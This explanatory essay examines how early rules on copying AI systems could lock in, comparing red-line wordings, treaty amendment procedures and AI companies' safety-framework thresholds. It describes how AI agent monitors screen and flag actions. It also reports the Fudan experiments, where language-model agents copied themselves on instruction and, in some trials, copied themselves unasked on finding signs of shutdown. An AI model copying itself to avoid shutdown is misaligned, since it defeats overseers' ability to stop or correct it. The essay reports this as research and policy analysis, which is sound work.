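# Lock-in of norms on AI replication: how early rules about copying AI systems could become hard to revise

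## What AI replication is, and how a norm about it can become fixed

AI replication is the creation of more running or stored copies of an AI system, whether a person or an AI starts the process. A large language model consists of a file of numbers set during training, called weights, and ordinary software that runs them. Training a leading model is expensive, but copying the file costs almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original. Anyone with the weights can run as many copies as they have computing power for.

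A replication norm is any rule or settled practice that defines which AI replication is acceptable, by whom and on what conditions. People have begun to write such rules. Scientists have proposed an international red line against AI systems that copy themselves without human approval. Several AI companies have set a capability threshold at which a model that could spread on its own would need stronger safeguards, and the European Union and some American states now have relevant laws.

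These norms are new, and the people who wrote them had little evidence about how copied systems behave at scale, so some will probably turn out to be wrong. They will be hard to correct if they are locked in. Lock-in is a state in which a rule, institution or set of values persists because changing it has become very difficult or impossible.

### Five activities under one name

"Replication" covers five quite different activities, and a rule written with one of them in mind can easily catch or miss another.

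The commonest is dull. An operator, meaning the company or person who runs a system, starts more instances (running copies) because there is more work to do. Some of the best figures on this come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the San Francisco company behind the Claude models published in September 2026. About 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little prompting, were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Software screens every action before an agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, which comes to at least 21,000 blocked actions. A second layer of software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which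 about 50 reach a human being, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. All of these figures are the company's own. The 30,000 also excludes the copies that serve customers, and it counts agents, which may not all run the same model.

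Agents also start other agents. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), today's agents can run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. A person approves the overall task, and the agent decides how much help it needs. If the helper runs the same model, this is self-replication in the broad sense of replication that the AI system itself carries out, with or without human approval. It is a limited form, though, because the weights stay on the operator's machines and the helper normally stops when its task ends.

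*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on testing models for dangerous abilities, defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself by copying its weights, application code and runtime environment onto other machines without human supervision. This is much narrower than what most people fear, which is a system that copies itself unasked. A sub-agent on the company's own servers falls well short of this definition. In the report's newest test scenario, an automated process keeps scaling down running services to reclaim resources, and the testers check whether the agent replicates itself under that threat. In their previous experiment, the agent could more easily keep its service available by expanding where it already was.

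*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, defines autonomous replication even more strictly. The system must also earn money, acquire new computing resources and adapt to obstacles and security measures. When the review came out, models already had many of the necessary abilities. They could set up cloud servers, write self-spreading code and, where security was simple, copy out their own weights. These abilities are still some way short of full autonomous replication against a competent defender.

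Building a successor produces a model with new weights, so the result isn't a copy. It still matters here because people who write rules tend to bundle it with copying, as the proposed international red line does, and because a model that trains the next one might pass on some of its dispositions. Anthropic places the stage at which Claude continuously improves Claude in the future, without giving a date. The closest outside look is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because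 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Finally, third parties copy models with open weights, meaning models whose developers have published the parameters, such as Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download, run and copy these models, and no operator counts the copies.

So what a ban covers depends on its wording. A ban on self-replication in the broad sense would forbid an agent from starting a helper that runs the same model, though starting helpers is now ordinary office work at Anthropic. A ban in the narrow sense would still allow a company to start a million copies by hand. Neither ban would apply to a person downloading Llama.

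### Lock-in and the terms around it

The vocabulary comes mostly from economics. Path dependence means that later options depend on earlier choices, including small or accidental ones. The economic historian Paul David made the idea famous in 1985 with an essay on the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout, firms bought the machines that typists knew, and the layout remained in use after typewriters were replaced. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled path dependence mathematically in 1989, and the political scientist Paul Pierson applied it to political institutions in 2000.

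Arthur's model has two technologies, A and B, and adopters who arrive in random order. Some naturally prefer A and some prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more adopters choose it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) lists Arthur's reasons for this: learning effects, network externalities (a product is worth more to each user when others use it too) and economies of scale.

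Take someone who prefers A. She gets *a* + *rn* from A and *b* + *rm* from B, where *a* is larger than *b*, *n* and *m* are the numbers who have already chosen A and B, and *r* is the gain from each earlier adopter. She chooses B once its lead, *m* − *n*, exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. By chance, an early run of people who prefer B can push the lead past that point. From then on everyone chooses B, whatever their taste, and the lead keeps growing. Sooner or later such a run occurs for A or B, so one technology, not necessarily the better one, always ends up with all the new adopters.

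Rules can become locked in too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses railways as an example. The Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over track widths in Britain. The gauge it set also replaced more than twenty incompatible ones in the United States, which he attributes largely to the Union's victory in the Civil War. Following Pierson, he attributes lock-in less to technical merit than to coordination, sunk costs, organisational routines, governance arrangements and small accidents.

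Value lock-in happens when the values that guide a society or its AI systems become fixed, possibly for a very long time. It is a larger idea than the lock-in of a technical standard such as track width, which can happen without fixing anyone's values. The philosopher William MacAskill popularised the term in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where it means an event after which a single value system, or set of value systems, persists for an extremely long time. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, had already argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that a civilisation permanently stuck in a terrible order would be an existential catastrophe, as extinction would. Copying AI systems is relevant because, as Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* points out, death has so far made it harder for any set of values to persist, and digital minds with exact replicas need not die.

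A rule is entrenched when it is harder to change than an ordinary rule, either by design or because of the interests and habits that grow around it. The standard example of entrenchment by design is the United States Constitution, which normally can be amended only with the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Entrenchment comes in degrees, with lock-in as the most extreme, and many entrenched rules do eventually change.

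Rules can also fail in the opposite direction through rule drift, in which a rule gradually weakens or changes meaning without an open decision to replace it. The political scientist Jacob Hacker used "drift" in 2004 for social programmes whose text stayed the same while the risks they covered changed. The same could happen to a rule that allows a new AI copy only with human approval. A company running 30,000 agents at once can't have a person consider each new copy, so "approval" could come to mean a setting that somebody switched on months earlier.

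Value drift is gradual change in the values of AI systems or institutions, over time or over successive copies. A plain copy of a file doesn't drift, since its numbers are identical to the original's. Drift needs a source of variation, such as copies that keep learning or developers who retrain them for different jobs. Selection can then make some variants more common than others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* raises the concern that copies that are better at evading detection, making money or resisting interference will replace the others, without anyone having chosen those traits.

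### Why early rules harden

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can control it easily but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, firms, equipment and habits have grown around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

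Collingridge was writing about technologies, but his dilemma seems to hold for rules about technologies too. A cautious early rule can also prevent the experience that would show whether the caution was necessary. For example, a ban on letting a system copy itself, even in a sealed laboratory, would keep researchers from learning how such systems behave.

Six mechanisms do most of the work of making a replication norm hard to revise:

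- Coordination on a shared rule. Developers, cloud companies and auditors set up their checks around one rule, so whoever leaves it alone loses the benefit of common practice, even if the new rule is better.
- Interests built on the rule. Jedlička imagines workers, service firms and infrastructure providers who depend on AI joining its entrepreneurs in a bloc that defends further expansion. A company whose agents already put in six times its employees' hours would presumably fight a cap on the number of copies.
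- Veto points, the stages at which somebody can block a change. A company policy may have one, the board. A treaty that needs unanimous consent to amend has as many as it has members.
- Definitions copied from text to text. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both define an "AI system" in words close to those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). If the OECD finds a mistake and corrects its own text, the other two stay as they are.
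- Moral stigma. Once people regard a practice as shameful, anyone who proposes an exception risks their reputation just by raising it, and the evidence for an exception may never get a hearing.
- Physical irreversibility. A government can repeal a permission to publish weights, but the repeal doesn't delete the copies already on other people's disks.

The last of these makes only permissions hard to reverse. A country that bans the release of weights can allow it later, but one that has allowed it can't return to the situation before the release. The other five can hold a ban in place as firmly as a permission.

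### An illustration with fifty developers

Some invented numbers show how coordination alone can hold a worse rule in place. They are an illustration and measure nothing real.

Suppose fifty developers all follow replication rule A, which is worth 10 to each of them, while rule B would be worth 12. Under either rule, a developer gains another 0.1 for each other developer who follows the same rule, perhaps because they can share tests, auditors and standard contracts.

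A developer who stays with rule A gets 10 + (49 × 0.1) = 14.9, while one who moves to B alone gets 12, so nobody moves alone. If all fifty moved together, each would get 12 + 4.9 = 16.9, a gain of 2 each and 100 in total. Developers can remain stuck with rule A even if they are all competent and honest and none of them likes it.

Fifteen developers would have to move to B to break the deadlock. If *k* developers have already moved, one who is still on A gets 14.9 − 0.1*k* by staying and 12 + 0.1*k* by moving, so moving is better once *k* reaches 15. The first fifteen would each fall to 13.4 initially, but the other thirty-five would then have reason to follow one after another. A regulator or a binding agreement among fifteen companies could bring this about, but one company could not, even with excellent arguments.

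The number of developers also matters. With only twenty, staying on A yields 11.9 and moving alone to B yields 12, so the first developer to notice would switch and the rest would follow. In a large field, the same flawed rule would persist. This illustrates half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is hard to change once it is widely adopted. The example leaves out the other half, that its effects are hard to predict early on, because everyone in the example knows that B is worth 12. In practice, developers would be arguing about B's value.

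Real developers would also differ in how many others must move before they do. Hila retells an example in the spirit of the economist Thomas Schelling, about a party where no one is dancing. One brave person starts, which gets a few others dancing, and they in turn draw in a few more. A single keen developer could likewise have a very large effect if the others' thresholds are closely spaced, but almost none if there is a gap between them.

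### Doubts about lock-in

People often assert that something will lock in without explaining what would hold it there. Jedlička makes a similar complaint about two accounts of gradual disempowerment, the idea that humans could lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over more of economic, cultural and political life. The accounts, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, contain feedback that makes the loss of influence worse but, he argues, none that slows it, so in them society drifts towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the past, people have usually opposed changes that threatened them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded protective rules on the use of AI.

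He accepts that lock-in is real and is criticising those scenarios, but his complaint also applies to claims about lock-in. Anyone who claims that a ban on self-replication would become permanent should be able to say who would defend it, what people would lose by changing it, and who might organise against it. The six mechanisms above suggest where to look for answers, but they don't show that any particular norm has locked in.

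In "The Fable of the Keys" (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence that a rival keyboard was better than QWERTY and found it weak. If QWERTY is about as good as the alternative, its long survival is not evidence of a harmful mistake. Similarly, a replication norm that lasts forty years may have lasted because it was right. To show that lock-in is harmful, we need evidence that the rule persists and that a better one was available whose benefits would have justified the switch.

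Even real lock-in may not be permanent. Hila treats such equilibria as locally stable, so they can tip if conditions change enough. Jedlička thinks full global standardisation of AI rules is unlikely because the institutions of the United States, the European Union and China differ too much. If he is right, the fifty developers are several smaller groups, some of which might be small enough to switch rules, and rule B may already be in force somewhere, with results that the others can examine. Published weights are the exception, because a model that one country allows its developers to release is soon available in every country, including those that chose the stricter rule.

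## The proposed international red line on self-replication

The best-known norm on AI replication is a proposed red line (a prohibition meant to hold under all circumstances) against AI systems copying themselves without human permission. No treaty contains it yet, and scientists and campaigners have reworded it several times since 2017, which was easy because it wasn't binding. If governments adopt one version in a treaty, changing a single word could take years, so the differences between versions matter more than they might seem to.

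### From Asilomar to the Global Call

The idea goes back to January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California. Participants drew up 23 principles for AI. The 22nd requires strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity, but it does not prohibit developers from building them.

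Western and Chinese researchers proposed a red line on self-replication at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines, and the first is that no AI should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories meant this to cover both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. They presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the meeting.

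IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers should have to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems won't cross red lines such as those from Beijing. If a legislature enacted that proposal as written, a sentence from a two-day meeting would become a condition for building advanced AI before anyone had tested it as a rule.

So far, though, people have changed the red line's wording each time they repeated it. In March 2025, members of a World Economic Forum council on AI, including Russell, put "No self-replication" on a list of possible red lines. Their article, *AI red lines*, defines this as a ban on AI systems autonomously creating copies of themselves. Human approval would make no difference, because the list covers things an AI must not do even when a person asks. Yet the article opens with "unauthorized self-replication"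 as its example, so its contributors don't seem to have settled whether permission matters. They also stressed that they weren't advocating any of the items as regulation.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed the open letter, which is run by two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. The signatories want governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Replication comes up only in the accompanying questions and answers, which give the example of a ban on developing or deploying systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves "without explicit human authorization". This wording restores the requirement for human permission but drops the requirement for "assistance". The organisers credit it to a consensus of Chinese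 and American scientists, but the scientists in Beijing had agreed on a stricter version. The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

### What the Beijing wording covers

The Beijing sentence restricts what a system is *able* to do, which makes approval an awkward condition, because a system that can copy itself with its operator's approval can normally do so without it. To prevent that, someone has to add a safeguard, such as storing the weights where the system can't read them or requiring a key that a person holds. The same model might then comply in a well-guarded data centre and violate the rule on a laptop, so an inspector would have to examine where the model runs as well as the model itself.

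"Copy" includes new systems of similar or greater ability, so a successor model with different weights would count. A sub-agent probably would too. When an agent starts a helper on the same model, the helper is a second running system with the same abilities. A lawyer could still argue that no copy was made, because the agent requested another session from software that the operator runs and didn't duplicate the file of weights. A helper that runs a weaker, cheaper model would fall outside the rule, so a company could comply by letting its agents start only helpers less capable than themselves.

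The phrase "explicit human approval" leaves open whose approval counts and what it has to cover. Suppose someone asks an agent to check a large body of code, and the agent starts nine helpers. That person has approved the task but has probably never thought about the helpers. If approving the task is enough, the requirement restricts almost nothing, but requiring separate approval for each copy would be unworkable at the scale on which Anthropic already runs agents.

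"And assistance" is the strangest part. Taken literally, it means a human must take part in the copying as well as permit it, presumably so that no system could manage the whole process alone. But if assistance means performing some step, any agent that starts helpers by itself breaks the rule, even with approval. If it only means supplying the servers and the login, almost every copy has human assistance, because people supply the servers. The Global Call's organisers dropped the word, which removed both this problem and the extra safeguard.

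An approved agent that starts sub-agents breaks the Beijing rule on the strict reading but not on the loose one. The signatories were probably thinking of a system that spreads to other people's computers, since agents that delegate to other agents were still mostly a curiosity in March 2024. But an inspector twenty years from now would have to apply the rule as worded, even if the signatories meant something narrower.

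The table below applies three of the wordings to five cases, treating each wording as a rule about acts. It omits Asilomar because the 22nd Asilomar principle doesn't prohibit any of the five cases outright.

| Case | IDAIS, Beijing | World Economic Forum | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person starts a thousand copies | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| An agent starts an equally able helper within an approved task | Forbidden, unless approving the task and supplying servers are enough | Forbidden | Allowed, if approving the task is enough |
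| A system copies itself because a person told it to | Forbidden, unless a person also helps | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A system copies itself unasked | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An agent trains a stronger successor in an approved project | Forbidden, unless people also help | Not covered | Allowed |

The three agree only about a system that copies itself without being asked and a person who makes copies by hand. Most of what AI companies do with agents today falls between these two cases.

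### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI had already crossed the line. They tested two systems, one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and one on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. They ran ten trials with each system, telling it to replicate itself and then leaving it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. The Llama system succeeded in five trials and the Qwen system in nine, and neither ever refused.

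In a larger follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems, again with ten trials each, and 11 copied themselves at least once. The best two succeeded in 70% of trials. One ran on a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters and the other on a Qwen model with only 32 billion. Even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, small enough for a decent personal computer, succeeded in 30%. More capable models generally did better, with a correlation of about 0.69 between success and a score for general ability. Ten trials give only a rough rate, since seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. But the main finding, that fairly ordinary models of 2024 could copy themselves at all, doesn't depend on the exact rate.

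The Fudan result seemed to contradict OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own leading models on replication-related tasks and reported little risk. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests failed to bring out everything the models could do. But both findings could be right, because the tests differed. Customers use a model like OpenAI's o1 over the internet without access to its weights, and an agent built on it has no access either. OpenAI and DeepMind therefore tested whether their models could install some other, openly available model, along with related tasks. The Fudan systems ran on open models and had access to their own files.

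It is harder to settle whether a system crosses a red line by copying itself on instruction. In the main experiments a human gave the order, which looks like explicit approval and would make the act legitimate under the Global Call's wording. Pan and colleagues have a good answer under the Beijing wording, since nobody helped once a trial had started, but a critic could reply that supplying the hardware and access to it was assistance. The team's best argument is that if no system should be *able* to do this alone, the systems that did it had crossed the line, whoever gave the order. The earliest successful model dates from June 2024, so on this reading the red line was crossed about three months after it was proposed.

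The follow-up also reports behaviour that would violate every wording except Asilomar's. In some trials, a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without explicit instructions. The researchers built the scenario to test whether this could happen, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it would be in ordinary use. The shutdown test in the 2024 paper is weaker evidence, because the instruction to copy came from code the researchers had added.

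The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites expert forecasts that AI could begin replicating and spreading on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median of 2027. The Fudan team also wants the red line, but says AI crossed it in 2024. The dates differ by about three years, mainly because the Fudan team counts an AI copying itself onto a machine within its reach, while the forecasts are about AI surviving on the internet. No institution is responsible for deciding between the two, and the Fudan results triggered no agreed response.

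### What governments signed in autumn 2026

Discussions of red lines had started to leave out replication before governments signed anything. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss red lines, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises their ideas, on which they didn't fully agree. They counted attempts at autonomous self-replication among the unacceptable risks, but the red lines they discussed for loss of control would instead stop models from updating their own weights in real time, deny them direct access to the hardware that hosts them and to large cloud or financial services, and ban hidden coordination between them. Denying models access to hardware and cloud services would also make copying difficult, without requiring anyone to define a copy.

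On 21 September 2026 the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* with 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The signatories want companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The call doesn't specify those thresholds, contains no red lines, and doesn't mention replication or self-improvement.

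The next text came on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Élysée calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It doesn't mention replication or self-improvement either. It lists loss of control as one risk among several, and in it developers promise mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control". That promise doesn't cover the case the red line is meant to prevent, a copy running on machines that the developer doesn't control.

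According to the Dutch page, nine states and nine companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six states and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, which helps run the Global Call, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* quotes the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau, who does not object to the content but expects a voluntary text without regulators to fail.

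The end-of-2026 deadline therefore looks unlikely to be met. The Global Call's main demand was an agreement with robust enforcement, but its organisers planned for something more modest by December, either a UN General Assembly resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching treaty talks. On 10 November, with about seven weeks left, the closest thing to an agreement was the Paris declaration, which is neither of these and contains no red lines.

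The campaigners had by then moved on to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. On 24 September, the organisers issued the *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026), which recalled the deadline, asked governments to open negotiations immediately and made limiting self-improvement its main demand. It does not mention replication. Four days later, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response to the leaders, made a similar demand and cited the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. The Beijing sentence had covered both copying and improvement, but these later demands cover only improvement.

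Some legislators want to go further and ban artificial superintelligence. In September, Alex Sobel MP introduced a private member's bill in the British Parliament to do this, drafted by the nonprofit ControlAI. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security through its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" (Mondaq, 2026). A system that could spread beyond anyone's reach might well meet this definition, although it doesn't mention copying. The bill has poor prospects, because the British government has rejected a milder proposal for emergency powers to switch off AI systems. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed an Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, with a wider moratorium until the country has safety regulations.

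Many of these newer demands come with an end condition. The campaigners would limit self-improvement until it can be done safely, and Sanders and Casar would lift their moratorium once regulations exist. The Beijing red line has no end condition. A conditional ban is easier to lift when the evidence changes, but somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met, and developers will want to influence that judgment.

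### How a treaty version could change

The Global Call's organisers want any future treaty to have three pillars: a clear list of prohibitions, verification, and an independent body to oversee it. These pillars don't include a rule for revising the treaty, but the organisers name several existing treaties as precedents, and three of those have very different procedures for changing them.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a fast and a slow procedure for changing its rules. The fast one, called *adjustment*, lets the parties change the amounts and dates for chemicals that the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, even those that voted against it, without further ratification.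 The original treaty only required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs. The parties used adjustments in 1990 and 1992 to turn this into a full phase-out by 1996.

Adding a new group of chemicals takes an *amendment*, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted the HFC amendment in Kigali in October 2016. It came into force in 2019, and the United States ratified it in 2022.

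The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar split in its Article XV. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference, votes from a majority of all parties with none against, and ratification by every state that voted for it, so a single state can block it. Changes to the list of chemicals, and to most of the annexes on technical or administrative points, follow a simplified route. If the convention's Executive Council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved and binds all parties 180 days after the official notice. If a party objects, the regular conference can decide by a two-thirds majority. The parties used this route to list the Novichok nerve agents after the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018. They agreed in November 2019, and the new entries took effect in June 2020.

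Nobody has amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A majority of its parties must approve an amendment, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every other party on the 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, so any one of some thirty governments could block a change. The same states must then all ratify the amendment, which binds only the parties that have ratified it.

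Suppose a treaty contained the Beijing sentence, and most parties later wanted to delete "and assistance" so that approved agents could legally start helpers. Under a rule like the NPT's, with the leading AI countries in the place of the nuclear powers, the United States or China could block the change. Under the chemical convention's ordinary procedure, any party could block it. If the treaty defined "assistance" in an annex, the parties might be able to change the definition through the simplified procedure, but an opponent would object, with some justification, that a change in what the treaty forbids isn't technical. The Montreal procedure would let the parties quickly change a number, such as how many copies an agent may start under one approval, but not delete "and assistance".

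A red line on self-replication may also need more frequent review than the Montreal Protocol requires. The protocol's parties rely on scientific assessments at least every four years, which suits chemicals that stay in the atmosphere for decades. But delegation between agents had become routine at Anthropic by the summer of 2026, only about two and a half years after the Beijing meeting.

Even the NPT isn't locked in completely, since a party can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it would in 2003. But leaving frees only that country, and a bad definition would still bind the parties that stay.

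### A simple line or a frozen definition

Supporters of a fixed red line have good reasons to keep it crude. Rival governments can agree more easily on a short prohibition than on a long code with exceptions, and the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describe red lines as the lowest common denominator for states. Breaches of a short prohibition are also easier to recognise. And if an AI system did spread beyond human control, there might be no second chance to write the rule. The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes roughly this argument in his endorsement of the Global Call.

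Exceptions also tend to grow. The Future Society reports that participants in the London discussion expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight is enough. An approval clause is an obvious place to apply those arguments. "No self-replication, even on request" leaves much less room for rule drift than "no self-replication without authorisation", because it has no exception for authorised replication that could be widened.

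The objection is that simplicity only helps if the line is in the right place. The World Economic Forum article proposed that a good red line should be clear, obviously justified, and valid across contexts, countries and times. A ban on every autonomous copy does badly on all three today. People disagree about what a copy is, agents routinely start helpers without obvious harm, and a rule that made sense for the systems of 2024 already fits those of 2026 poorly. The participants in London noticed the same problem with self-improvement, where any limit will look arbitrary because AI already helps to build AI. Several of the proposals they discussed were for monitoring and adjustable thresholds.

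The NPT shows the effect of freezing a definition. It recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if that country exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India tested one in 1974 and can't join as a nuclear power without an amendment, so it has stayed outside. Many people think this is a good result, because a movable date would have rewarded every new nuclear power. But the fixed date worked because an explosion is easy to identify and the negotiators knew which countries had carried one out. Nobody could draw up a comparable list of self-replicating AI systems, as the argument over the Fudan results shows.

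The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, listed or not. Its lists, which can be revised, mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. Novichok agents were therefore illegal as weapons before they were listed. A replication treaty on this model could permanently forbid AI systems from setting up copies that their operators can't find and shut down, and leave the tests and the meaning of "approval" to an annex. An AI system could then legally start nine helpers on a company's own servers, but it could not copy itself unasked onto a stranger's machine, however the annex defined approval.

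The annex would then be the weak point. States with large AI industries could loosen the tests a little at each meeting until the main prohibition had no practical effect, without ever voting to repeal it. A version of Montreal's double majority would help prevent this. A looser test would need a majority among countries with leading AI companies and another among those without them, so the AI powers couldn't pass it by themselves.

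## Replication thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

A company can change its own rule on replication without anyone else's agreement, and three leading developers did so within six months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework, a document in which a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and says what it will do if a model has them. All three frameworks originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate on its own. Anthropic removed this requirement on 15 October 2024, Google DeepMind on 4 February 2025 and OpenAI on 15 April 2025. Safety frameworks began as voluntary, though some laws now require large developers to publish one.

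### Anthropic's original trigger

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability".

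Anthropic defined those signs by a set of tasks that were simpler steps towards surviving and spreading on the internet. Each would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic listed five tasks as placeholders and expected them to change. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it was at ASL-3 if it passed half the tasks.

Anthropic deliberately set this bar low because it wanted an early warning and reasoned that developers could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. If attempts are independent, a model with a 10% success rate on a task has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With the same success rate on all five tasks, it would have about a 77% chance of passing three or more and so reaching ASL-3.

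Anthropic committed to pause training if a model came close to ASL-3 before the matching security was ready. It used a test of replication to decide when this security was needed, but the security was mainly meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic didn't expect an ASL-3 model to escape by itself, because the model probably couldn't survive in the real world or get past even simple security measures. A thief might later improve a stolen model until it could spread, but Anthropic called that risk small.

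In its early guesses about ASL-4, Anthropic described a more dangerous model, one that could clearly replicate, accumulate resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, although a focused human effort could still stop it. Anthropic never made this a threshold.

### From threshold to checkpoint to changelog

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the replication trigger with a "checkpoint". A model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Replication appears only as an example of what a more autonomous model might be able to do.

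The old rule automatically required higher safeguards if a model passed the tests. Under the new one, Anthropic would instead run more tests, report on its progress and "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard. The automatic requirement for higher safeguards moved to a new threshold for AI research, which a model would cross by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or by dramatically speeding up AI progress.

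Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presents the new version as more flexible and nuanced. The changelog explains in two sentences why Anthropic removed one of the two routes to ASL-3. Anthropic had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and it now believed that the abilities it had originally considered did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. It did not say what had changed its mind. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, calls the change a downgrade and complains that Anthropic gave no explanation. That is slightly unfair, given the changelog, but the explanation is short for such a large change.

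Another critical post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, points out a less obvious loss. The 2023 policy was about containment, including stopping a model from escaping on its own, whereas the 2024 policy was only about security against theft. The difference hardly mattered at ASL-3, as the post concedes, but it would have mattered at higher levels.

In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its latest evaluations had replaced the placeholder tasks before it changed the policy, although the old policy arguably required a formal update first. Anthropic thought the new tests were better and the risk minimal, and it may have been right about both. This was still a mild case of rule drift, because for a time the company used one test while its published policy described another.

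Two small revisions followed in 2025. On 31 March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. Keeping that promise might have required it to write something firmer about real-world replication, which it had tentatively planned for ASL-4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of 14 May, keeps the checkpoint and still mentions autonomous replication in the same brackets.

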